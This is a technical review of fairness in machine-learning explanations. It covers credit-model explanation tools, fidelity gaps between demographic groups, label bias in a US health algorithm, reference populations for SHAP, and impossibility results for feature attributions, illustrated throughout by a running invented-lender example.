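*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested tools for explaining rejections and for finding the source of a gap between groups. The research organisation FinRegLab and two Stanford professors ran the project, using tools from seven companies and some free ones. The models predicted default from real US credit records, so nobody knew the true causes of their disparities. The researchers therefore checked whether the inputs a tool named did better than inputs picked at random.

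For the reasons in rejection notices, the tools named four inputs for each of 3,000 rejected applicants. One check looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on those four inputs. If the model would approve that neighbour, something else must have mattered. Another check improved the four inputs and recorded how often the model then approved the applicant. On complex models, the averages were:

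| How the tool chose the four inputs | Neighbours approved | Rejections reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest SHAP values counting against the applicant | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

LIME did little better than chance. Small choices also mattered. Some tools ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP values and ignored their direction, which can list an input that helped the applicant as a reason for rejection. With these tools, the model approved up to 24% of the neighbours.

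The neighbour check would catch an omission that raises an explanation's score on the faithfulness measures. If the invented lender gives only income as its reason, half of the applicants without steady income have loans, so the explanation must be missing a reason. If the lender gives both income and district, the model approves no neighbours and the explanation passes.

For the fair-lending task, the tools listed the ten inputs that contributed most to the difference between minority and other applicants. The researchers resampled the applicants so that a listed input had the same distribution in both groups, then recalculated the ratio of the groups' approval rates. For the invented lender, resampling by district would raise the ratio from 0.67 to 1, while resampling by income would not change it.

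Tools that combined an input's importance to the model with its correlation with minority status did well. Equalising a single input they named raised the ratio by 0.17 on average, and the inputs named by the SHAP-based tools beat random inputs 98% of the time. When tools ignored importance, equalising the input they named raised the ratio by only 0.06 and beat random inputs 19% of the time. An input can differ greatly between groups and still have little effect on the model's decisions. However, resampling on one input also changes others correlated with it, so an improvement does not prove that the named input is the cause.

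Knowing the main inputs behind the gap did not make it easy to remove. When the researchers retrained the models without those inputs, as companies had recommended, predictions got worse and disparities hardly shrank. Automated searches for fairer versions of the whole model worked much better. In one comparison, the original models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of others, and the fairest alternatives raised minority approvals by 10 to 20 percentage points. Dropping district would close the invented lender's gap completely, but a model with hundreds of related inputs can recover much of the dropped information from the rest.

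### Suspected and unsuspected biases

The clearest successes depended on someone choosing in advance which attribute to test. The hate-speech test used a list of identity words, the best credit tools used an estimate of each applicant's minority status, and TCAV needed the tag supplied as a concept. It also helped if the bias was in something a reader could point to, such as a word, a tag or a credit input. The methods struggled with a blurred background, which affects much of an image at once, even when the researchers knew it was there.

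This limits how much explanations add, because anyone who can list the identity words can also swap them and measure the bias directly, which worked better for choosing between models. Explanations are more useful when there are too many inputs to test one by one, as in the credit models, because they can narrow the search to a few inputs worth investigating.

An explanation can easily name district as an input to the invented lender's decisions, but readers would find it hard to suspect that district is a proxy. None of these experiments planted a proxy like that in a lending model and showed the explanations to people who did not know about it. Such a test would also need a fair lender for comparison, such as the savings lender, because a reader who objects to every input except income would reject both.

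## Comparing the quality of explanations between groups

An explanation method can do well on average and still describe one group's decisions badly. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, checked for this by calculating a surrogate's fidelity separately for each group. They use two measures of the *fidelity gap*:

shortfall of the worst-served group = overall fidelity − lowest fidelity in any group

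mean gap between groups = average of |Fⱼ − Fₖ| over all pairs of groups

Here Fⱼ is the fidelity in group j. The surrogate "approve people with steady income" matches 75% of the invented lender's decisions. It differs from the lender only on people in district 1 without steady income, 200 of them in A and 50 in B, so its fidelity is 60% in A and 90% in B. Fidelity in A is therefore 15 points below the overall figure, and the gap between the groups is 30 points.

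The lender favours A, but the surrogate shows no outcome gap. Half of each group has steady income, so the surrogate approves 50% of both. These figures therefore do not show that A has more reason to complain, even though the surrogate misdescribes its members more often.

### Where the 30 points go

Balagopalan and colleagues prove a simple theorem about such cases. Let M(x) be the model's decision about a person and E(x) the surrogate's, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The residual r(x) = E(x) − M(x) is −1 when the surrogate wrongly shows a rejection, +1 when it wrongly shows an approval and 0 when the two agree. Since E(x) = M(x) + r(x) for every person, the same holds for the averages in each group:

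mean E in A = mean M in A + mean r in A

mean E in B = mean M in B + mean r in B

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the theorem:

surrogate's outcome gap − model's outcome gap = mean r in A − mean r in B

For the lender, the mean residuals are −0.4 in A and −0.1 in B. Their difference is −0.3, which is exactly the 30 points missing from the surrogate. A different surrogate, "approve people in district 1", errs in the other direction:

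| Surrogate | Fidelity in A | Fidelity in B | Mean residual in A | Mean residual in B | Surrogate's outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve people with steady income | 60% | 90% | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0 points |
| Approve people in district 1 | 90% | 60% | −0.1 | −0.4 | 60 points |

Both surrogates have 75% fidelity overall and a fidelity gap of 30 points, but one hides the bias and the other doubles it.

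Equal fidelity doesn't guarantee the right outcome gap either, because the theorem depends on the direction of the errors. If a surrogate wrongly rejected 10% of group A and wrongly approved 10% of group B, its fidelity would be 90% in both groups, but it would show a gap of 10 points instead of 30.

The theorem also covers LIME, which fits a separate surrogate for each person. The theorem is more useful as a warning to people who see only the surrogate than as a way to measure bias, since anyone who can calculate the residuals can also measure the outcome gap directly.

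High overall fidelity protects small groups least. If a surrogate has 95% fidelity and all its errors fall on a group that makes up 10% of the population, it misdescribes half of that group. In general, the share of a group that a surrogate misdescribes can be as high as

(1 − overall fidelity) / group's share of the population

up to a maximum of 100%. If all the errors in the example go in the same direction, the surrogate's outcome gap is also wrong by 50 points.

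### Gaps in real data

Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity gaps on four datasets. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each, without the protected attribute, and explained both with LIME, SHAP, a generalised additive model and a small decision tree. For the neural networks, the gaps in percentage points included:

| People | Prediction | Groups | LIME, shortfall | LIME, mean gap | Tree, shortfall | Tree, mean gap |
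|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,842 adults | Income over $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 20,427 law students | Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| 21,139 intensive care patients | Death | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 6,150 defendants | Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The paper's introduction reports gaps of up to 7% between groups and fidelity up to 21% below average. The 21% is LIME's shortfall for law students, and MIT News' *In bias we trust?* links the 7% to race in the same data. But the 7% understates the study's results, since LIME's gap between the sexes was 20.6 points on the income data. Gaps were mostly smaller for the logistic regressions, which LIME's linear surrogates can approximate more easily.

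The worst-served group is often the largest. On the income data, LIME's fidelity for the worse-served sex falls below its overall average by a third of the gap between the sexes, so that sex must make up about two-thirds of the people, which in these data means men. The largest group had the lowest fidelity in seven of the 16 combinations of dataset, model and global surrogate.

SHAP had no fidelity gaps in the main test, because its contributions add up exactly to the model's output. They do so only if the explanation includes every input, and gaps appeared when the researchers used fewer. A gap would also appear at the invented lender if it reported only income's SHAP contribution. The average score is 0.55, so the explanation would imply a score of 0.75 for people with steady income and 0.35 for everyone else. With a threshold of 0.45, these scores give the same decisions as the rule "approve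 people with steady income", which has 60% fidelity in A and 90% in B.

To estimate the effect on decisions, the researchers simulated an admissions officer who sees a prediction about a law school applicant and an explanation of it. They assumed that when the prediction is right, the officer decides correctly 92.8% of the time with a good explanation and 90% with a poor one. When the prediction is wrong, they assumed 65% with a good explanation and 68% with a poor one, since a poor explanation may expose the mistake. In the simulation, larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences between men and women in how often the officer was right. Krzysztof Gajos, a computer scientist who was not involved, told MIT News that the difference was around 1 percentage point. That estimate is uncertain, because the researchers took the figures for good explanations from an experiment with beer reviews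 and chose figures for poor ones that seemed reasonable.

### Causes and remedies

A fidelity gap can come from the data or the model as well as from the explanation method. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, simulated 20,000 people in two groups, introduced one problem at a time and explained the resulting models with LIME. The largest gaps between the groups, all for neural networks, were:

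| Problem | Fidelity gap (points) |
|---|---|
| One group is scarce in the training data | 1.6 |
| The model lacks an input that affects the outcome | 1.6 |
| The training data cover only part of one group's range | 4.5 |
| The same input predicts the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 |

The last problem, known as *concept shift*, had by far the largest effect. The gap reached 27.6 points when the network did not receive group as an input, and 5.9 when it did. A likely reason is that the network could largely infer group from the other inputs and change its predictions sharply at the boundary between the groups, which a straight line fits poorly. Organisations often leave out the protected attribute to make a model fairer, but this can make its explanations less equal.

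With logistic regression, the gap stayed below 1 point even under strong concept shift, but the model's own accuracy differed more between the groups as the shift grew. A model can be equally easy to explain for all groups because it is too simple to predict one group's outcomes well.

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by changing how they trained the surrogates. For LIME, they used a method called Just Train Twice, which fits a local surrogate, then fits it again with more weight on the altered copies of the case that it got wrong. The method needs no group labels, which suits LIME because the copies are artificial and don't belong to a group. It narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three datasets but not on the data about defendants, and gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. For the decision trees, the researchers balanced the training data so that the groups were equal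 in size. This did not help consistently, and it substantially widened one gap on the intensive care data.

The researchers also tried making the underlying models fairer. On the law student data, training a neural network to reduce its outcome gap cut the decision tree's fidelity gap from 7.4 to 0.8 points. That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because they had trained the original network on equal numbers of students who passed and failed, but not the fairer one. An ordinary network trained without this balancing had a fidelity gap of 3.9 points, so about half of the improvement probably did not come from making the network fairer.

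If the gap comes from a relationship that differs between groups, a separate surrogate for each group may work better than reweighting a single one. But the invented lender uses one formula for everyone, so each group would need the same rule. The surrogate falls short there because it leaves out district, and adding district would bring fidelity to 100% in both groups.

### When measures of quality disagree

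A method can have equal fidelity in two groups and still serve one of them worse in another way. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, compared four qualities of explanations:

- fidelity;
- stability, or whether similar people get similar explanations;
- consistency, or whether repeated runs give the same explanation for one person;
- sparsity, or how few inputs have a noticeable weight.

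Researchers tested six attribution methods on linear models and neural networks, using data on credit, students and COMPAS defendants. Of 162 comparisons between groups, 30 (18.5%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% level. Differences in sparsity and in the main measure of fidelity were the most common, each appearing in 11 of 36 comparisons, while consistency differed in only one. Of the 20 combinations of data, model and method with any difference, half showed it on only one measure, so an auditor who checked a single measure could easily miss a difference.

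Integrated gradients and SHAP had significant differences between groups most often. This is consistent with SHAP's zero gaps in the other study because the two studies measured fidelity differently. Dai and colleagues kept the five inputs an explanation ranked highest unchanged, made small random changes to the rest and recorded how much the output changed. SHAP's contributions can add up perfectly and still do badly on this test, for example if the sixth input also has a large effect.

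A difference in sparsity between groups may also accurately reflect the model. If the model uses more inputs for one group, forcing that group's explanations to be as short as the other's would make them less faithful.

In medical images, the choice of measure can change which group appears to get worse explanations. *Are Explanations Faithful Across Skin Tones?*, from 2026, tested heatmaps meant to show which parts of a skin image led to a diagnosis. For classifiers built on DINOv3, a general image model, deletion and insertion curves both showed significant gaps between skin tones, but in opposite directions. PanDerm, a dermatology model, had no significant gap in explanation quality and smaller differences in accuracy.

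Differences in the model's confidence could cause such a reversal. Explanations score better when the area under the deletion curve is smaller and the area under the insertion curve is larger. Suppose one group's areas are 0.30 for deletion and 0.70 for insertion, and the model is 20% less confident at every step for another group. The second group's areas would be 0.24 and 0.56, which is better on deletion and worse on insertion, even if the heatmaps are equally good. Dividing each curve by the model's confidence in the original image would remove this effect.

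Language models that write their own reasons need different measures, because there is no surrogate to compare with the model. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks the model to justify its decision and then to justify the opposite decision in the same case. It turns the two texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates

score = 1 − cosine similarity of the two texts

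A low score means the explanation hardly changes with the decision. If scores are lower for one group, its members may be getting more generic explanations. But a high score does not mean an explanation is faithful, since a model could generate a different false explanation for each decision.

### Agreement with experts

Researchers can also compare explanations with what human experts consider important, which measures plausibility, not faithfulness. In *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback*, Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues (2023) studied a system that rates surgeons' stitching from video and highlights the frames that matter most. Trained raters marked the frames that showed poor technique. The researchers scored how well the highlighted frames matched the marked ones on a scale from 0 to 1, on which random highlighting would score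 about 0.3.

At the University of Southern California, the match for needle handling was about 0.54 when surgeons operated on smaller prostates and 0.47 on larger ones. A German hospital had no gap, and in Houston the gap was reversed, at 0.58 for smaller prostates and 0.63 for larger ones. All three used the same system, which the researchers had trained only on the Californian videos. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a check done elsewhere applies to its own surgeons.

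To correct the gaps, the researchers added a component that learns from the raters' markings to predict which frames are important. For the worse-served group, the match rose from about 0.50 to 0.60 in California, from 0.62 to 0.75 in Germany and from 0.64 to 0.80 in Houston. The correction worked less well for needle driving, the step in which the surgeon pushes the needle through tissue.

The new component could highlight the right frames even if the skill rating depended on other frames. The ratings became more accurate in most tests, which is some evidence that the training also changed the rating itself. Matching the experts may be enough for a surgeon who wants to improve, but not for one who suspects that the rating is biased, because the raters marked signs of poor technique and not whatever else the system might have used. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human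 Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), which studies hate speech classifiers, also compares explanations with human judgements, so closing the gaps it measures would not show that the explanations are equally faithful.

### Should explanations be the same for every group?

Popoola and Sheppard propose a single condition behind these various measures. Among people with the same relevant features, the distribution of explanations should not depend on group:

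P(E | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E | X_rel = x, A = b)

A lender might approve two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, yet the explanations might show that debt counted more heavily against one and income more strongly in favour of the other. Comparing only the outcomes would miss this difference in treatment, which has been called *procedural bias*.

Applying the condition requires deciding which features are relevant. Popoola and Sheppard include everything except the protected attribute and its proxies. If district is a proxy, only income is relevant at the invented lender. Among people without steady income, living in district 1 adds 0.15 to the score of 80% of A but only 20% of B, so the marginal SHAP explanations violate the condition. If district is relevant, people with the same income and address get the same explanation, and the condition holds. Other explanations give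 different results:

| Explanation | If only income is relevant | If income and district are relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | Violates the condition | Meets it |
| Conditional SHAP, with group as a feature | Violates it | Violates it |
| "Approve people with steady income" | Meets it | Meets it |

Conditional SHAP fails in both cases because it attributes part of the prediction to group membership. The surrogate that shows none of the 30-point gap always passes, because the condition compares explanations only with one another, not with the model. Sending everyone a letter that reads "we applied our lending policy" would pass for the same reason. Also checking the explanations' fidelity to the model would rule out the surrogate, but would not determine whether district is relevant.

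Statistics cannot fully settle whether district counts as a proxy for group, because the answer under Sharma's Bayes factor test depends on the limit the lender chooses. A very strict definition of a proxy may exclude every useful feature. When Balagopalan and colleagues kept only the law student features that carried no information about race, their models predicted the same result for every student. Someone therefore has to decide how much information about group a useful feature may carry, which is much the same as deciding whether the lender may use district at all.

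Even if people agreed on the relevant features, some groups could still get worse explanations than others. In the SHAP narratives that Van den Bulck and colleagues tested, errors about work experience depended on how much experience a person had, not on their sex. If experience is a relevant feature, the narratives could meet the condition for these errors even though more women than men received false explanations.

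## Bias in the labels and gaps in the data

Even a perfectly faithful explanation is only guaranteed to match the model. If the label was a poor measure of what the organisation cared about, the explanation will describe the resulting prediction accurately without revealing that error. The best-documented example comes from American health care.

### Costs in place of health needs

Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of these algorithms, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for its extra-care programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those who scored above the 55th.

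The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The label was a patient's total medical costs in the following year. By that standard the algorithm was fair, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

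Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8, and their diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia were more severe. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of costs understates Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poor access to transport, the demands of work and childcare, and lower trust in the health system.

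To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The study did not test explanations, but suppose SHAP were applied to two patients with the same illnesses, one of whom saw fewer specialists last year and cost $1,800 less to treat. SHAP would attribute that patient's lower score mainly to lower past costs and fewer visits. This explanation would be faithful to the model, and a doctor would probably find it sensible, since healthier people usually cost less. Race would contribute nothing under the marginal version of SHAP.

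Comparing the groups' selection rates would not reveal the bias either. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so the gap favoured them. Their average score was also slightly higher. Dividing that difference among the inputs, the method that traced the invented lender's gap to district, would only show why Black patients scored higher. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with a measure of health that the model had not been trained to predict.

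### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three models in the same way, again without race, to predict different labels. For patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores, the results were:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of the group who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
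| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are defensible, yet the choice among them can nearly double the share of Black patients. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, while 18.3% would have been if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is direct evidence that checking a label against an independent measure can lead to a large improvement, although it comes from past records rather than a new programme in use.

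The independent measure may also be biased. People need to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so a count of recorded conditions may understate illness among those with poor access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues also used blood tests and blood pressure readings, which depend less on a doctor's judgement but still require a visit.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

Labels can also be missing for a whole group of people. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, a problem known as *selective labels*. The invented lender would have repayment records for the 750 applicants it approved and none for the 250 it rejected, who make up 40% of B and 10% of A. Amsterdam's Smart Check had the same limitation, because it was trained only on applications that someone had investigated.

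Suppose the lender trains a new model on its repayment records:

| Steady income | Lives in district 1 | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 95% |
| yes | no | 90% |
| no | yes | 85% |
| no | no | unknown |

A model that adds the effects of income and district would predict 85 + 90 − 95 = 80% for the group missing from its training data. The true rate could be 60% or 90%. SHAP would still explain the prediction exactly, starting from an average prediction of 87.5% and subtracting 5 points for income and 2.5 for district. These numbers look just as reliable as those for an applicant whose prediction is based on 250 repayment records.

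The lender could fill the gap in its data by approving a random sample of the people it would normally reject. If it lent to 50 of them and 40 repaid, it could estimate the whole group's repayment rate at 80%, with a 95% interval from about 69% to 91%. Some of those loans would lose money, but without them the lender cannot learn from its own records whether its rejections are justified.

### Compared with whom?

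The data used to compute an explanation can also affect whether it reveals a bias. SHAP's contributions depend on the *reference population*, the people whose values replace the inputs it leaves out. For the invented lender's original formula and the same rejected applicant from group B, marginal SHAP gives:

| Reference population | Average score | Income | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 applicants | 0.55 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
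| Group A | 0.64 | −0.20 | −0.24 |
| Group B | 0.46 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| The 750 approved applicants | 0.67 | −0.27 | −0.20 |

The applicant's district is the main reason for the low score in a comparison with group A, but it hardly matters in a comparison with group B, because most people in B also live outside district 1. A lender that compares applicants with "people like you" could therefore hide the bias unintentionally. If it used each applicant's own group as the reference, district's average contribution would be zero in both groups, and the 0.18 difference in mean scores would remain only in the starting averages of 0.64 and 0.46, which few readers would examine.

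Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the reference population is part of the question an explanation answers and should be chosen deliberately. A student who asks why an essay got a B+ probably wants a comparison with essays that got an A−, not with every essay. Merrick and Taly tested the idea on a model trained on data from the lending platform Lending Club. The model gave a high-income borrower a 0.28 risk of default. Compared with all applicants, the borrower's credit score, income and debt ratio each contributed 0.00 to that risk. Compared with accepted applicants, these factors contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts contributed the most in both comparisons.

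Software often chooses the reference population by default. According to *RelShap* (2026), common methods draw it from the training data alone, which is harmless when the training data and the full data have similar distributions. The distributions differ when labels are selective, because a model trained on repayment records has only approved applicants in its training data.

Data about other people can also affect the explanation a person gets by changing the model. In a simulation in *VARSHAP* (2025), changing how the inputs determined one patient group's outcomes altered the SHAP values of a patient whose inputs were far from that group's. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that sorting ages into fewer bands lowered age's SHAP values, which could move a protected attribute down the list of reasons for a decision.

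Each explanation could state its reference population in one line, which would let an auditor ask for a different comparison. Merrick and Taly show that changing the reference population changes the explanation, but they did not test whether readers understand explanations better when they know which population was used.

### People missing from the data

Merrick and Taly also describe an imaginary moving company whose model recommends every man and no woman. Women make up 10% of its data, and none of them lifts well. For a man who lifts well, conditional SHAP gives sex and lifting ability 0.05 each, as though the model used both equally. This happens because everyone in the data who lifts well is a man, so knowing that someone lifts well is enough to predict a recommendation. The lack of strong women in the data makes a purely sexist rule look half based on lifting ability.

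Marginal SHAP correctly gives sex 0.10 and lifting 0. But to do this, it must run the model on a woman who lifts well, and the data contain no such person. Partial dependence and LIME also run the model on such artificial cases, and a complex model's output for them may be almost arbitrary. This problem affects small groups more, because their members cover fewer of the possible combinations of features. An analyst can check for it by counting how many real people resemble the artificial cases.

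### Concepts that someone has to supply

Concept-based explanations can have gaps even when the data are complete. One method, TCAV, was tested on X-rays by Adebayo and colleagues. An analyst collects examples of a concept, such as striped images, and a set of random examples. The analyst then trains a simple classifier to distinguish the two sets using the network's activations, which gives a direction that represents the concept. TCAV calculates how often a small step in that direction would raise the network's output for a particular class.

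A concept-based explanation covers only the concepts the analyst thought of. If a lender's model processed application documents and the analyst supplied "stable job" and "regular savings" but not "lives in district 1", the explanation could not show any effect of the address.

The examples used to represent a concept can also introduce bias. If every picture chosen for "surgical gown" shows a man, the direction may partly represent men, and the explanation would then attribute the model's reliance on gender to the gown. Popoola and Sheppard list "conceptual bias" among the fairness problems of these methods. Analysts can add protected attributes and known proxies to every set of concepts, but they would still miss proxies they do not suspect.

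### Showing the uncertainty

Organisations could also show how much data lies behind each explanation. Merrick and Taly prove that a marginal SHAP contribution is the average of the contributions from comparing the applicant with one reference person at a time. This gives a simple 95% interval:

average contribution ± 1.96 × s / √N

Here s is the standard deviation of the one-person contributions and N is the number of reference people. For the invented lender's rejected applicant, district contributes −0.30 when the reference person is in district 1 and 0 otherwise, so s is 0.15. With 100 reference people, district's contribution is −0.15 ± 0.03 and income's is −0.20 ± 0.04. About 2% of samples of this size would wrongly rank district above income.

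Explanations of real models can be much less stable. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions five times in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, drawing 100 new reference people each time. For a neural network trained on a large set of credit records, the most important input differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. On two smaller datasets, it stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs. A rejected borrower could therefore receive a different main reason because the lender ran the software again. Some of the variation may have come from other random steps in the software.

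Summarising the reference data into a few typical cases made the runs agree much more closely. But on the credit records, the three most important inputs then often differed from those found with the full training data. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the explanation several times and reporting how much the results vary. This takes a lot of computing time, since a single run for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

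These intervals measure only the uncertainty that comes from sampling the reference people. They would be narrow for the model trained on repayment records, even though it made its 80% prediction without data on anyone like the applicant. The explanation should therefore also give the number of similar people whose outcomes the lender knows, which here is zero.

### Who takes part in studies of explanations

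Research on whether explanations work has its own representation gap. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 studies, published between 2012 and mid-2022, that asked people about explanations of AI decisions. Almost half did not report where the participants came from. The other 107 were distributed as follows:

| Participants | Studies | Studies that generalised beyond the people they sampled |
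|---|---|---|
| Only from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries | 87 | 63 |
| Only from other countries | 9 | 5 |
| Mixed | 11 | 7 |

Studies with broad conclusions did not have significantly more diverse samples than more cautious ones. The coding was strict, and a study counted as generalising if it contained even one unqualified sentence such as "users prefer X". By this standard, 28 of the 34 literature reviews that Peters and Carman examined also generalised too broadly. The DARPA review by Mueller and colleagues was one of only two that mentioned relevant cultural differences, but it also made broad claims about what "people" prefer.

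Culture may affect how well an explanation of AI suits its readers. In psychological studies, Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's character or beliefs, while participants in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often cited circumstances and social norms. Most explanations of AI list factors inside the model, so Peters and Carman suspect that these explanations suit Western readers better. This is still a hypothesis, because the psychological studies were about human behaviour and none of the 206 studies compared how people respond to the two kinds of explanation.

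No one appears to have repeated an explanation experiment across cultures since then. The closest evidence is *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), an experiment with 2,400 people in six countries. The effects of making an AI system more humanlike differed between countries, but the experiment did not concern explanations. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends repeating earlier studies with different groups of users, because differences in expertise may explain many of their conflicting results.

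Peters and Carman ask researchers to report participants' backgrounds, state how far the results apply, and recruit through more diverse platforms such as Prolific. Participants recruited this way may still differ from the people affected by the decisions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) recruited 128 people through Prolific to judge explanations of credit risk and other predictions. Of these, 95% used AI at least weekly and 59% used explanation tools that often. Both rates are probably lower among people whom a lender turns down.

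## What an outsider can conclude from explanations alone

Most ways of finding bias require the model, its data or knowledge of which group each applicant belongs to. A rejected applicant, a journalist or a regulator without access to the model may have only some decisions and their explanations. To find bias, they have to infer from these how the model treats other people.

### Ruling out possible models

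Günther and colleagues start with the set of models an outsider thinks the organisation might be using, such as all decision trees with up to five levels. Learning one decision rules out every model that would have decided that case differently. An explanation is *informative* if it also narrows down what the remaining models could predict for other people. To test this, one would draw a random sample of people and list every pattern of predictions the remaining models could produce for them. The explanation is informative if it has a nonzero chance of shortening the list.

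Suppose the invented lender's rejected applicant knows that the lender considers only steady income and district, and that the four kinds of applicant are equally common. The lender could approve or reject each kind, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible rules:

| What the applicant learns | Rules still possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 16 |
| The rejection | 8 |
| The rejection, and an anchor: "no steady income and outside district 1" (100% precision) | 8 |
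| The rejection, and a counterfactual: "with steady income, we would have approved your loan" | 4 |
| The rejection, and marginal SHAP values for the decision: −0.375 for income and −0.375 for district | 1 |

The anchor adds nothing because it covers only people exactly like the applicant. The SHAP values add up to −0.75, so the average approval rate must be 75%, and the lender must approve the other three kinds of applicant. An outsider can therefore work out the whole rule from one letter, but not the 30-point gap.

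### Models with no limit on complexity

With only 16 possible rules, a single explanation can rule out many of them. If inputs vary continuously and the model can be as complex as its owner likes, Günther and colleagues prove that the same kinds of explanation can be completely uninformative:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable models | Models whose gradient is limited in size and cannot change quickly |
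| Marginal SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with less than 100% precision | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | – | Decision trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Decision trees of any depth, all continuous models | Trees with a known maximum depth |
| Closest possible counterfactual | – | Decision trees of any depth, all continuous models |

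The negative results rely on the gaps between the people in any sample, where a flexible model can give almost any output. For example, adding wiggles to a straight-line score can give the gradient at one applicant's exact inputs almost any value without moving anyone's score by more than 0.001. SHAP uses more of the model, but it depends only on the average output and on cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant. When inputs are continuous, a random sample will almost never include such a case, so a deep enough tree can produce the given SHAP values and still give the people in the sample any outputs at all.

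Two kinds of explanation avoid this problem because they describe a whole region. A perfect anchor gives the decision for everyone who satisfies it, and the closest counterfactual implies that everyone nearer to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant. But in practice, the nearby counterfactual a program finds may not be the closest, and anchors usually need only 95% precision.

SHAP is uninformative even for generalised additive models if their curves can be trees of any depth. SHAP correctly gives how far each curve is above or below its average at the applicant's value, but the curve may jump just above or below that value. The usual argument for interpretable models therefore depends on publishing the curves themselves, not just sending people attributions calculated from them.

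Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results also hold for any finite number of them, provided that the anchors do not overlap. A journalist with 10,000 letters could learn a lot from the decisions in them, but the explanations would not rule out any further pattern of predictions for other people.

Certainty is a demanding standard, though. Training may rarely produce a model whose predictions change wildly between similar applicants, so an explanation could make some models much less likely without excluding them. Günther and colleagues leave such conclusions to future work. Their positive results are also weaker than they may seem, because an explanation counts as informative even if it narrows the predictions only in a tiny region around the applicant. They suggest that organisations state the model's complexity with each explanation, but an outsider would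 have to trust that statement.

### Reading an attribution

People often use an attribution to answer a narrower question, such as whether a higher income would raise their score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even at this. Its main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's contribution depends only on that input's effect.

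A model with one input shows the difficulty. Suppose applicants' savings are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A lender could set the score equal to savings, to one minus savings, or to 0.5 for everyone. An applicant with savings of 0.5 gets a score of 0.5 under all three models. That is also the average score, so savings contribute zero each time. Yet saving more would raise the applicant's score under the first model, lower it under the second and make no difference under the third.

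Now suppose an outsider uses attributions to decide between two possibilities, for example that the score rises with savings near this applicant or that it falls. *Sensitivity* and *specificity* are the chances of being right in each of the two cases, for whichever possible model is hardest to judge. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat a coin toss. The theorem assumes that the input varies continuously around the person's value and that the reference population includes people outside that small range. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that combine any behaviour near this person with simple bent lines elsewhere, as moderately large neural networks can. The theorem therefore does not apply to the invented lender, which uses a linear formula and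 yes-or-no inputs.

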